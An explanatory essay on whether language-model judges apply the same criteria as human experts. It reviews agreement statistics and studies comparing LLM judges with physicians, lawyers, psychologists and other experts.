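# Do language-model judges apply the criteria that human experts apply?

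## How a language model judges text and how its agreement with experts is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score, label or compare pieces of work, most often text from another language model. Developers use LLM judges where they would otherwise need experts, who are slow and expensive. Experts here are people trained in the field of the work, such as physicians for medical answers or lawyers for legal ones, rather than lay raters or crowdworkers. Older automatic measures are cheap, but many mainly count the words that a text shares with a reference answer, and an answer that gives the wrong dose can share nearly all its words with the correct one.

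The use of language-model judges has spread quickly. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used an LLM judge, of which 7 dated from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that checks on the judges have not kept up. Researchers have mostly correlated the judges' scores with human scores, which doesn't show whether the judges and the humans applied the same criteria.

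### What a judge receives and returns

A judge's input is the piece of work, usually the task it responds to, and instructions that name one or more criteria, the properties that count for or against the work. Some prompts add a reference answer, which the evaluator accepts as correct and supplies for comparison. The output is a score, a label or a ranking, often with a short explanation. A single-prompt judge does all this in one call, from general instructions and with no set sequence of checks. An invented prompt of that kind might read:

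> You are grading answers to patients' questions. Consider accuracy, completeness and clarity. Explain your view in two sentences, then give a score from 1 to 10. The patient wrote: "I take warfarin and my knee hurts. What can I take for the pain?" The answer was: "I'm sorry your knee is sore. Avoid ibuprofen, because with warfarin it raises the risk of bleeding. Paracetamol does not affect warfarin, so you can take it every day for as long as you need, up to the limit on the packet. Mention the knee at your next check-up."

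The model might reply that the answer gives a sound warning about ibuprofen and is clear but says little about follow-up, and score it 8. This score is a holistic judgement, a single overall verdict without separate verdicts on each criterion. It doesn't show the weights, meaning how much accuracy counted compared with clarity.

The same model could instead compare two answers and name the better one or declare a tie. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that comparison picks up small differences that separate scores can miss, and that its results shift less when the judge model changes, but that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems. The order of the answers can also sway the verdict. When two answers were very similar, GPT-4, the strongest judge of 2023, gave the same verdict after a swap in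 only 65% of cases. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran each comparison in both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties.

In a third form, the judge checks the answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria, often phrased as yes-or-no items. For the warfarin answer, one item might be "warns against ibuprofen" and another "says that regular paracetamol calls for an extra blood test". Splitting an evaluation into smaller judgements is called decomposition, and it needs an aggregation rule to combine them into one verdict. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) applied this form to the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. GPT-4.1 (released in April 2025) checked 3,474 summaries against 41,180 criteria, one request per criterion, and about three in ten of the criteria described content that a good answer should avoid. A rubric can also hold graded scores. In *BenGER*,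 a German law benchmark by Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) scored each case solution on ten dimensions with fixed weights that add up to 100 points. A table then converted the total into a grade from 0 to 18, with 50 points needed to pass.

Benchmark makers use judges to rank models on open-ended questions, and companies use them to test products before and after release. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, point to hundreds of documented deployments. Judges also supply rewards in training, which are scores that the model is trained to increase. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) includes a prompt for this purpose, to which the judge replies with only a whole number from 0 to 9. Many of the rubric-based systems surveyed in *Open Rubric System* (2026) combine their checks into one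 weighted reward. A judge's mistaken criterion does more damage in training than in ranking, because training shifts the model towards whatever the judge scores highly.

### Four ways to differ from an expert

Suppose a physician fails the warfarin answer. Taking paracetamol regularly for several days can strengthen warfarin's effect, so the sentence that denies any effect is false. A painful knee in someone on warfarin may also be bleeding inside the joint. At least four things could explain why the physician failed the answer and the judge gave it an 8.

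The judge may use different criteria from the physician. Perhaps it gave credit for the sympathetic opening, which the physician would never do, or didn't consider the warning signs of a bleed, which the physician checks for in every such answer. Li and colleagues found studies in which judges rewarded fluent language despite factual errors and mistook an assertive tone for professional credibility.

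The judge and the physician may also use the same criteria but weight them differently. A physician might fail an answer for one unsafe sentence, whatever its other merits, while the judge takes a little off for accuracy, gives full marks for clarity, and produces a score that is closer to an average.

The judge and the physician may also set different standards for the same criterion. For example, both may look for follow-up advice and find the same sentence about the next check-up, but the judge accepts it while the physician wants a blood test much sooner. One automated examiner in the healthcare review was lenient until it was instructed to mark more strictly.

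Finally, the judge may apply a shared criterion wrongly. The expert and the model both check whether the facts about drug interactions are right, but the model lacks the fact about paracetamol and marks a false sentence as true. A judge can also make mistakes when it has the knowledge it needs. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 misgraded elementary maths problems that it solved correctly when asked separately, apparently because the wrong answers it was grading misled it.

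All four faults can produce the same disagreement in scores, but they need different repairs. A rubric can supply a missing criterion, and an explicit aggregation rule can fix the weights. A reference answer helps when the judge misapplies criteria. When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve each maths problem first and then grade with its own solution in view, it accepted a wrong answer in 3 of 20 trials, down from 14. Adjusting every score by a constant can correct a judge that is too lenient or too strict, but only if the offset is the same across items, which it may not be. *MeditronFO* (2026) compared two judges on the same medical rubrics and found Gemma-4-31B more lenient than GPT-4.1 on items specific to one conversation and stricter on general ones.

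### Percentage agreement, kappa and correlation

An evaluator usually has only the experts' verdicts and the judge's, and must choose a statistic to compare them. Percentage agreement is the share of items on which the two verdicts match. It misleads when one verdict dominates. If experts pass 90 of 100 answers and the judge passes all 100, agreement is 90%, even though the judge caught none of the ten answers that the experts failed.

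Cohen's kappa corrects for matches that would arise by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each rater kept their own overall pass rate but assigned passes at random. In the example, the chance of a shared pass is 0.9 × 1.0 and the chance of a shared fail is 0.1 × 0, so pₑ is 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so the numerator and kappa are both 0. If the judge also fails ten answers, five of them among the experts' ten, agreement is still 90%, but pₑ drops to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa rises to 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. By a common convention, kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial". The two statistics also differ in real data, as in one study in the healthcare review that had 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59.

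Kappa can also mislead. When almost every answer deserves the same verdict, pₑ is so high that a few disagreements lower kappa sharply. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* attributes this paradox to uneven outcomes and to raters who favour one verdict. Some medical benchmarks, including *ClinConsensus* (2026), therefore report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each label. A label's F1 score is twice the number of items to which both raters gave that label, divided by the total number of times the two raters used it. The judge that passes everything scores 180/190 for "pass" and 0 for "fail", so its macro-F1 is 0.47.

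For numerical scores the usual statistic is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. It ignores whether one set is higher overall. If experts give five answers 2, 4, 5, 7 and 8 out of 10 and the judge gives them 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the judge is two points too high every time. With a pass mark of 6, the experts pass two answers and the judge passes four. This offset doesn't matter when the aim is only to find out which of two models is better, but it does when the score itself decides something, as in an exam. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) makes the same point about training rewards and feedback to students.

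Some language-model judges correlate well with human scores but fail a test of agreement. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 models mark answers against a reference. Thirty-six reached a correlation of 0.80 with the human average, but only 27 of those also matched the human annotators on a test based on kappa.

Agreement can also vary widely between criteria, which a single figure doesn't show. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), Gemini, Qwen and Kimi models judged replies to users with signs of psychosis by majority vote. Their verdicts had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus overall, but kappa for individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 0.97.

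### Why experts' agreement with each other is the yardstick

Experts do not agree perfectly with one another, so a judge should not be expected to reach a kappa of 1. Nagl and colleagues cite an experiment in which 23 graders marked the same 15 beginners' law exams. The highest and lowest grades for an answer differed by 6.47 points on average, on a scale of 0 to 18 where 4 is a pass. A judge that gave exactly the same grades as one of them would still disagree with many of the others. Nagl and colleagues therefore ask whether the judge deviates from human graders more than they deviate from one another, and most careful studies now use some version of this comparison. In *MeditronFO*, for instance, Gemma-4-31B had a macro-F1 of 0.698 against physicians' labels, while physicians scored 0.672 against each other.

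Statisticians have turned the idea into formal tests. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a model may replace a human annotator. A successor, *AltRA-Test* (2026), repeatedly draws small panels of human verdicts, swaps one verdict in each for the judge's, and supports replacement if the mixed panels agree no worse than the all-human ones. About 100 items are often enough. Agreement between several LLM judges is no substitute for human verdicts, because judges with the same bias can agree and all be wrong, as DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*.

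A judge can agree with experts more often than the experts agree with each other. Suppose that each expert gives the majority view on 90% of pass-or-fail questions and departs from it independently of the others. Two experts then agree on 82% of items (0.9² + 0.1²), while a judge that always gives the majority view agrees with each of them on 90%. Such a judge is more consistent than any one expert, but its verdicts are no better than the panel's, and the rate of agreement between experts would be different with a different panel.

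### The 2023 result on general chat

The best-known evidence in favour of LLM judges comes from Zheng and colleagues. They wrote 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, from roleplay to maths, and collected answers from six chat models. GPT-4 and 58 people then compared the answers in pairs. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 85% of votes and the humans agreed with one another on 81%, while random choice would give 50%. GPT-4 also agreed with 87% of votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare two anonymous models. With ties included, agreement on the 80 questions fell to 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% among humans.

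This was strong evidence about general chat, but it is weak evidence about expert work. The human raters were mostly graduate students, whom the study counted as experts because they were more skilled than average crowdworkers. They voted on which answer they preferred overall, combining accuracy, relevance and creativity, so we can't tell which of these criteria GPT-4 shared. Many pairs were also easy to judge. Agreement was near 100% when one model was far better than the other but about 70% when the two were close, and an examiner marking competent scripts mostly faces close cases.

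Newer judges don't agree with humans much more than GPT-4 did in 2023. Norman and colleagues tested 21 models released up to April 2026 on the same data and found 79–85% agreement but kappas of only 0.38–0.51. Chance agreement, their explanation for the gap, can explain only part of it, because with chance at one in three, 85% agreement would mean a kappa near 0.78. The percentages also leave out ties, which the kappas apparently include. Applying the kappa formula to the 2023 figures with ties, at the same chance level, gives about 0.49 for GPT-4 with humans and a little under 0.45 for humans with each other, so the new judges agree with humans roughly as much as the human raters agreed with each other.

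Kappa on the chat data also barely differs between a weak judge and a strong one. GPT-4o (May 2024) scores 0.451 and GPT-5.4 (March 2026) scores 0.457. On JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, they score 0.309 and 0.606, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) scores 0.875. A judge's agreement with chat preferences is therefore a poor guide to how well it can tell a right answer from a wrong one, which is a large part of what a physician or a law examiner has to do.

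## The view that strong judges already match experts

Supporters of LLM judges often argue that a judge can stand in for an expert if it disagrees with the experts no more than they disagree with each other. They say this makes verdicts cheaper without making them less reliable. On this view, a judge that makes mistakes is acceptable as long as it rates as well as the person it replaces.

### Law, finance and research ideas

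Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, had 182 legal and finance professionals write 1,100 tasks based on their work, each with 10 to 30 yes-or-no criteria. To choose a judge, the team had two experts and three models mark answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 against every criterion for 101 of the tasks. Each rater gave about 3,500 verdicts, based on the benchmark's average of 17.6 criteria per task. The experts agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.589. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini (both April 2025) averaged 0.605 and 0.603 with the experts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025), a small model, averaged 0.535. The team chose o4-mini because it cost less to run.

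The better judges' lead over the experts is too small to mean much, and it reverses on macro-F1 (0.813 between the experts, 0.802 for GPT-4.1). The team describes judges and experts as "on a par", which seems right. But agreement is only moderate, even though the writers had instructions to make each criterion objective enough for most readers to agree on it. The macro-F1 figures for both judges and experts are still higher than those published for HealthBench, OpenAI's rubric-based benchmark of 5,000 health conversations.

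Research ideas are harder to judge against a checklist. In *InsightPro*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested systems that propose ideas for AI research. Three experts scored 72 of the ideas on six dimensions, including contribution, importance, novelty and soundness, without knowing which system each idea came from. On average, the experts' scores correlated at 0.57 with one another, and those of GPT-6 Astra (2026) correlated at 0.59 with the experts'. The model matched the experts' level of agreement with one another on every dimension except soundness (whether the core argument holds), where the experts also agreed least. The result for novelty is better than one might expect, since other tests have found that models and experts can prefer different research questions.

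Another experiment in the same paper may explain the trouble with soundness. The team's system writes an idea as a short card and then expands it into a longer plan without changing the core idea. In the multi-agent version, the average soundness score from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5 after the expansion, while scores for contribution barely moved. Liu and colleagues conclude that soundness scores mainly reflect how detailed the description is. Experts might also rate the longer plan as sounder, since a detailed argument is easier to check, but the experts did not score both versions.

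All 72 ideas also came from systems running on GPT-6 Astra, so the model was scoring its own ideas. Scoring them all too high by the same amount would not affect the correlation, but the model may also miss flaws when scoring an idea that it missed when writing it, which could affect the correlation.

### Two medical tests

Agreement can be much higher on a narrow task. Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, studied 1,285 exchanges between 112 Mayo Clinic patients and a chatbot that answers questions about their surgery. Two physicians independently sorted each exchange into one of four classes, according to whether the question was within the chatbot's remit and whether the chatbot had handled it properly. They settled disagreements by discussion, with a third physician where necessary. Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) chose the same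 class as the physicians in 93.1% of cases, with a kappa of 0.852. It flagged 322 of the 357 replies that the physicians considered wrong, and 50 that they considered right. The two sets of labels gave similar estimates of the chatbot's overall accuracy, 72.2% from the physicians and 71.1% from the judge.

Although this judge worked in one call, its prompt was tailored to the task, so the result is little evidence of how Gemini 2.5 Flash would do with general instructions. The prompt laid out the physicians' scheme as a decision tree: first decide whether the question is in scope, then whether the reply is adequate, then assign the class. It also contained tie-breaking rules, worked examples and approved clinical guidance. Before the test on real patients, the team ran the judge on 132 invented questions and revised the prompt where the judge's verdicts differed from the physicians'.

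The 93.1% figure also doesn't establish parity on its own, because it measures the judge against the physicians' agreed verdict, not against how often they agreed before discussing a case. The same model ran both the chatbot and the judge, so the two could share errors. Collaco and colleagues say they have not shown equivalence with physicians, and they recommend the judge as a screening tool.

An ophthalmology study does include the comparison between doctors. Bulla, Lavinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, had a senior ophthalmologist and a resident rate the same 640 chatbot answers to questions that members of the public had posted under eye-health videos. The judge was a panel of Qwen3-235B (July 2025) and DeepSeek V3 (December 2024), with Llama 3.3 70B (December 2024) to break ties. The kappas were as follows:

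| Criterion | Judge and senior ophthalmologist | Judge and resident | The two doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.788 | 0.745 | 0.664 |
| Empathy | 0.791 | 0.736 | 0.650 |
| Completeness | 0.436 | 0.471 | 0.572 |

On accuracy and empathy, the judge agreed with each doctor more closely than the doctors agreed with each other. Two features of the study made accuracy easier to judge. The panel had a reference answer for every question, written by the senior ophthalmologist. The sample also contained many more wrong answers than usual. In the full set, nearly three quarters of the errors the panel found came from GPT-OSS-20b, the weakest of the four chatbots, and a weak model's errors may be easier to spot.

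The judge did worse than either doctor on completeness, even though completeness was defined simply as whether the answer addressed every medical question in the message. The panel gave higher completeness scores than the senior ophthalmologist did. In the Mayo Clinic study, the judge was stricter than the physicians. Half of the 50 false alarms were replies that the judge marked as incomplete or not specific enough but the physicians considered acceptable. So the judges' threshold for completeness differed from the doctors' in both studies, but it wasn't consistently stricter or more lenient.

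Older results show a similar weakness. Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Authority*, review an experiment by Diekmann and colleagues in which five open models from 2024 or earlier labelled 1,080 answers to patients' questions. On average, the models matched the experts' median label for 97.6% of answers when judging agreement with scientific consensus, but for only 68.2% when judging missing content and 48.6% when judging empathy. The first figure is high partly because few answers contradicted the consensus. Empathy may be less of a problem now, based on the ophthalmology study, where a top score required only explicit acknowledgement of the person's feelings. Omissions remain difficult, probably because a judge has to work out what is missing rather than check a statement in the answer.

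### Which tasks produce high agreement

Across 13 studies in the wider medical literature, Li and colleagues found correlations between judges and experts ranging from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Tasks with a narrow target were near the top of that range. GPT-4 (2023) reached 0.92 when Yao and colleagues used it to score information gathering in the style of a clinical skills exam, and a small model trained for the purpose reached 0.83 on clinical summaries. The low correlations came mostly from open-ended counselling and from clinical texts scored on many dimensions at once. For example, GPT-4o (2024) reached 0.48 on counselling replies in a study by Cai and colleagues.

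Subject matter alone doesn't explain the difference, because the highest correlation, 0.94, comes from Luo and Laban's work on psychosocial safety, which is close to counselling. DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) achieved it on one dimension of a five-part rubric, whereas the counselling figure covers five subjective dimensions. Judges seem to do well when the rubric specifies what to look for and the evidence is visible in the text. Part of the spread may also come from the samples, since any two raters' scores correlate better on a mixture of terrible and excellent answers than on a set of middling ones.

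Li and colleagues found another 13 comparisons that reported percentage agreement, which ranged from 66% to 96%. Agreement was 89% for fact-checking hospital-course summaries one statement at a time, and 73% for mental-health counselling. The lowest figure came from a technical task with a recent model, GPT-5.2 (December 2025). It agreed with the experts 66% of the time on whether a biomedical term matched a database entry exactly, was broader, was narrower or was unrelated. Fine distinctions can apparently be as difficult for a judge as subjective ones.

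Results also differ between criteria within a single task. Williams and colleagues, whom Collaco and colleagues cite, compared how several judges and clinicians evaluated answers to community health workers' questions. The best judge was equivalent to a human on only 4 of 11 criteria.

### How much the judge's strength matters

There is some evidence that stronger judges agree more closely with experts. Liu and colleagues compared five judges on the same 72 ideas, and average correlation with the experts ranged from 0.43 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.59 for GPT-6 Astra. Ranking the models by this correlation gave the same order as ranking them by the quality of the ideas they generated. In *PRBench*, too, the small model trailed the others.

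The gains are less obvious among models that are already good. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini are almost level in *PRBench*, and a 2026 model had about the same kappa as GPT-4o on the general chat data from 2023. One possible reason is that the experts' inconsistency limits how closely any judge can agree with them. If each expert's score is a shared judgement plus independent error, and two experts correlate at 0.57, then even a judge that reproduced the shared judgement perfectly would correlate with each of them at only √0.57, or about 0.75. On that assumption, GPT-6 Astra, at 0.59, is about as noisy as one expert and still has room to improve.

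How well a judge performs can depend more on the task than on the model. GPT-4 from 2023 did very well at scoring clinical information gathering, while much newer models did poorly on other tasks. Results for the same model can also vary sharply with the items it judges. Li and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) had a kappa of 0.78 with humans when it validated medical concepts, but only 0.24 on concepts that the researchers had altered. A judge that matches experts on ordinary answers may therefore not match them on unusual ones.

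### Small samples and single experts

Much of the evidence rests on very few experts. In *SecRespond* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), AI agents investigated hacked servers and wrote reports, which were graded by three judge models released in 2026 (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro). A security expert also marked ten agents' work on each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The correlation between the expert's and the judges' scores was 0.96, and the weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones, was 0.94. These are among the highest figures reported, but because there was only one expert, they can't be compared with the agreement between experts, and they don't show whether the judges would agree as well with a different expert.

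Small samples leave the comparison uncertain even with several experts. With 72 ideas, a correlation of 0.59 on any one dimension has a 95% interval of roughly 0.42 to 0.72, so the data can't distinguish a judge that is slightly better than an expert from one that is clearly worse. In *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026), two researchers with chemistry expertise scored 60 pieces of reasoning by AI agents that were planning experiments. The judge's scores were the average of those from GPT-5.4 (March 2026) and Claude Opus 4.7. For how well the agents predicted the results of an experiment, the judge had rank correlations of 0.86 and 0.92 with the two researchers, who had 0.94 with each other. For how well the agents chose experiments, the judge's correlations were 0.82 and 0.58, and the interval for the lower one was −0.12 to 0.88.

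The intervals are so wide because each correlation is based on only ten averages, one for each model behind the agents. The averages show whether the judge ranks the ten models as a chemist would, which may be all that a benchmark needs. But disagreements about individual pieces of reasoning can cancel out in an average, so a judge could rank the models correctly and still score many of those pieces differently from a chemist.

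Whether a judge matches experts also depends on whether it is compared with individual experts or with their combined judgment. An average of several experts' scores is less noisy than one expert's scores, so a competent rater will correlate better with the average. If three experts correlate at 0.57 with one another, a fourth like them should correlate at about 0.67 with their average. A judge's correlation of 0.59 would therefore match the experts if it were measured against them individually, but not if it were measured against their average. The difference can be larger with labels than with scores, because a judge can easily agree with at least one expert when the experts are divided. Li and colleagues describe a judge that agreed with at least one expert in 83% of cases but with the majority in only 51%.

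### Applying criteria and choosing them

Even if all of these figures are accurate, judges may not look for what experts look for. In most of the studies, experts had written the criteria before the judge saw any work. The security benchmark used checkpoints that security experts had designed, and the Mayo Clinic judge followed the physicians' own decision tree. Agreement in these studies shows that a judge can apply the experts' criteria, but it doesn't show that the judge would have chosen them.

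For example, one criterion in *PRBench* takes points off if the answer discusses Section 355 of the US tax code, which is irrelevant to the question. A judge only has to notice that the answer discusses Section 355, but whoever wrote the criterion had to know that the section doesn't apply and that a plausible answer might bring it up. The instructions to the writers required each criterion to contain all the information needed for scoring. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it means that much of the expertise goes into writing the rubric rather than grading with it.

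The experts in *PRBench* also gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10. Because the criteria and weights are fixed, a judge can differ from the experts only by setting a different standard for a criterion or applying it wrongly, and the kappa of 0.60 covers only those two kinds of disagreement. The prompts in *InsightPro* define general dimensions such as contribution and importance, but the judge has to decide what makes a particular idea important. *InsightPro* is therefore better evidence for the view than the higher figures from the Mayo Clinic, although a judge and an expert can still give an idea the same score for different reasons.

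Supporters can reply that most users need a judge to apply stated criteria. Exam boards have marking schemes and hospitals have protocols, but they lack the expert time to apply them. Chung and colleagues, whose work Genovese and colleagues review, needed 1,618 hours of clinicians' time to label 13,290 statements from hospital records. *PRBench* tested 20 models three times each against 19,356 criteria, which required more than a million verdicts. No panel of lawyers and financiers would produce that many, so without a language-model judge there would often be no evaluation at all.

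This is a good reply for benchmarks and routine monitoring if the criteria are sound, but agreement between judges and experts can't guarantee that they are. When Kuroki and colleagues instructed their agents to follow four explicit reasoning steps, the judges' average scores for prediction, the criterion on which judges and chemists had agreed most closely, rose for all nine models tested. The agents' success at the actual task, identifying a chemical mechanism, changed by between −5.5 and +4.5 percentage points, with no clear improvement for any model.

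The reply also doesn't cover a user who has no expert criteria and just asks a model whether an answer is good, unless the model can write suitable criteria itself. The warfarin prompt, with its three general criteria, is much closer to that situation. The Mayo Clinic judge had a decision tree and clinical guidance, and the ophthalmology panel had a specialist's answer to every question, so neither result shows how a judge would do with so little information.

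## The view that judges reward different things from experts

Critics argue that LLM judges look for different things from experts, giving too much credit for detail and fluent wording and too little weight to whether an answer is true, safe and suitable for its reader. The best evidence for this view comes from studies in which experts explained their verdicts.

### Dietitians and psychologists against GPT-4

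Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare pairs of answers. Each group saw 25 instructions from its own field, on topics such as food allergies or anxiety, with one answer from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5-turbo. The experts chose the better answer overall, then answered two narrower questions about each pair, such as which answer was clearer, and briefly explained each choice. GPT-4 (2023) judged the same pairs, once with general instructions and once with an instruction to act as an expert in the field. Ten lay users per field later chose the better answer overall. Agreement on that choice was as follows:

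| | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay users | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 acting as an expert, with lay users | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4's percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests that each of the 25 instructions counted once. If so, acting as an expert changed GPT-4's agreement by one instruction in each field, which could easily be chance. GPT-4 agreed with lay users on four more instructions than with the dietitians and five more than with the psychologists. Szymanski and colleagues report that the gap between lay users and experts is highly significant, but their test presumably counted every person's vote separately, and votes on the same 25 pairs are not independent.

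In their written reasons, experts in both fields put accuracy and safety first. One dietitian rejected a misleading claim about carbohydrates, and another wanted to hear about the dangers of a ketogenic diet rather than its benefits for someone with diabetes. GPT-4 often overlooked such errors and gaps, and its explanations mostly repeated details from the instruction or the answer.

The experts and GPT-4 also judged clarity differently. The experts wanted short, well-organised answers in words that a client would understand, while GPT-4 tended to rate the more detailed answer as clearer. The experts objected to detail when it hindered the client, but one dietitian praised an answer for explaining to the client why each food was on the list. GPT-4 and the experts mostly agreed about referrals, and both favoured answers that told the reader to see a professional.

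GPT-4's explanations are weaker evidence than the experts' choices. The researchers asked for the explanations after GPT-4 had chosen and limited them to two or three sentences, so they may not describe what determined the choice and may leave out faults that affected it.

### A law exam with two sets of marks

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a ruling on an invented case. The official examining committee marked the models' rulings, and so did GPT-4o (May 2024), which was given the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The pass mark was 50 out of 100.

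| Author of the ruling | Committee, total | GPT-4o, total | Committee, use of legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o, use of legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6, a small Polish model | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

GPT-4o would have comfortably passed all three rulings, but the committee failed them all and would have disqualified them for fundamental errors whatever their marks. GPT-4o's marks were too high by 51, 60 and 77 points, so subtracting a constant would not correct them. GPT-4o also ranked Claude's ruling first, whereas the committee preferred GPT-4.1's, and GPT-4o marked the worst ruling only five points below the best.

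The largest gap was in the use of the law. The committee found citations of articles that don't exist, real provisions applied to the wrong questions, and legal costs allocated to the wrong party. GPT-4.1 quoted earlier decisions that had little to do with the case. GPT-4o's feedback overlooked most of these faults and focused on surface features. For language, the committee gave the two stronger rulings 7 out of 10, and GPT-4o gave them 8.

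The test was small, and the judge was already a year old. The committee also seems to have known that models had written the rulings, which may have made it stricter. But strictness could hardly explain a gap of 77 points, and the committee did give the models credit for what they did well, including 18 out of 20 for the construction of GPT-4.1's ruling.

### Judges of 2025 in medicine

*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, recruited 100 mental health professionals to rate answers to 100 questions from a public counselling forum. Each question had one answer from a therapist and three from language models. Five professionals rated each answer on six dimensions, marked the passages they objected to and explained why. Nine models, the newest of which was GPT-5 (August 2025), then rated the same answers by the same criteria.

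Most judges gave higher scores than the professionals did, especially on factual consistency, where they often gave perfect or near-perfect marks. Every judge gave the answers the lowest possible toxicity scores, even when professionals had flagged a passage as harmful or dismissive. Most judges also identified none of the sentences that at least two professionals had marked as toxic or factually wrong.

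The results on ranking are less clear. *CounselBench* reports that only GPT-5 ranked the four sources of answers much as the professionals did. In its main example of a wrong ranking, every judge placed Gemini 1.5 Pro above GPT-4, while the professionals placed it below. But the professionals gave Gemini an average of 3.26 out of 5 and GPT-4 an average of 3.28, which is practically a tie.

In a second experiment, ten of the professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke six specific faults, such as recommending a medication or speculating about symptoms. Five others checked 1,080 answers from nine models for these faults, and eight judges did the same using a definition and an example of each fault. Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) had the highest F1 score, 0.50, and GPT-5 scored 0.49. These scores are very low. The professionals found the fault in about 26% of the answers, so a judge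 that flagged every answer would have scored about 0.42.

Claude's F1 score and its accuracy of 70% together imply that it flagged about a third of the answers, more than the professionals did, so leniency can't explain this second result. It caught nearly 60% of the faults they had found, but more than half of its flags were on answers they had cleared. So a judge can miss harm when it gives a general rating and still flag too many answers when it looks for a particular fault. Telling it to be stricter in the second case would produce more false positives.

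In *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and three paediatric rheumatologists score a model's treatment recommendations for ten patients from 1 to 3. GPT-5's average was higher on all four criteria, by 0.1 to 0.5 points. However, it failed some recommendations on safety because they lacked details of dosing and monitoring, while the rheumatologists scored those cases higher.

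Barbaric and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 followed guidelines more strictly, while the rheumatologists also drew on experience and newer evidence. For example, the rheumatologists objected when the model recommended methotrexate on the grounds that it had worked before, because those patients had been taking it with other drugs. In two of the four cases that GPT-5 marked as failures, the rheumatologists pointed out the same problem but gave a better score, so they shared the judge's criterion and differed only in how much weight they gave it. The study had ten patients, and its rheumatologists rarely recommended the same treatment as one another, so it can suggest such differences but can't measure them.

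Judges seem to assess the content of an answer better than its likely effect on the reader. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (2026) compared four judges with experts across 70,000 ratings of seven attributes. The judges were reliable on guidance and informativeness, less precise on empathy, and partly unreliable on safety and relevance. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a judge gave the same label as an expert to 77% of 30 replies in mental-health scenarios involving teenagers. They disagreed mainly when the expert inferred an unstated meaning.

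### What models look for in research papers

The judges in these medical and legal studies mostly used criteria that people gave them. Peer review shows more directly which criteria a model chooses, because a reviewer decides which strengths and weaknesses to raise.

In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) had eight models review 685 papers that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had rejected. They labelled each point in a review by its target, such as the method or the experiments, and by its aspect, such as validity, novelty or clarity. They compared the models' points with those in the meta-review, in which a senior reviewer explains the decision. Two points counted as a match if they had the same labels, even if they made different criticisms. DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) matched the experts best,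 but still had an F1 score of only 0.37.

That score is hard to interpret without knowing how well two human reviewers would match on the same measure. The pattern of disagreement is more useful. All eight models concentrated on technical validity. They often praised papers for novelty but rarely criticised a lack of it, while the experts made that criticism much more often. The choice of papers may exaggerate this difference, because meta-reviews of rejected papers concentrate on the reasons for rejection, and lack of novelty is a common one.

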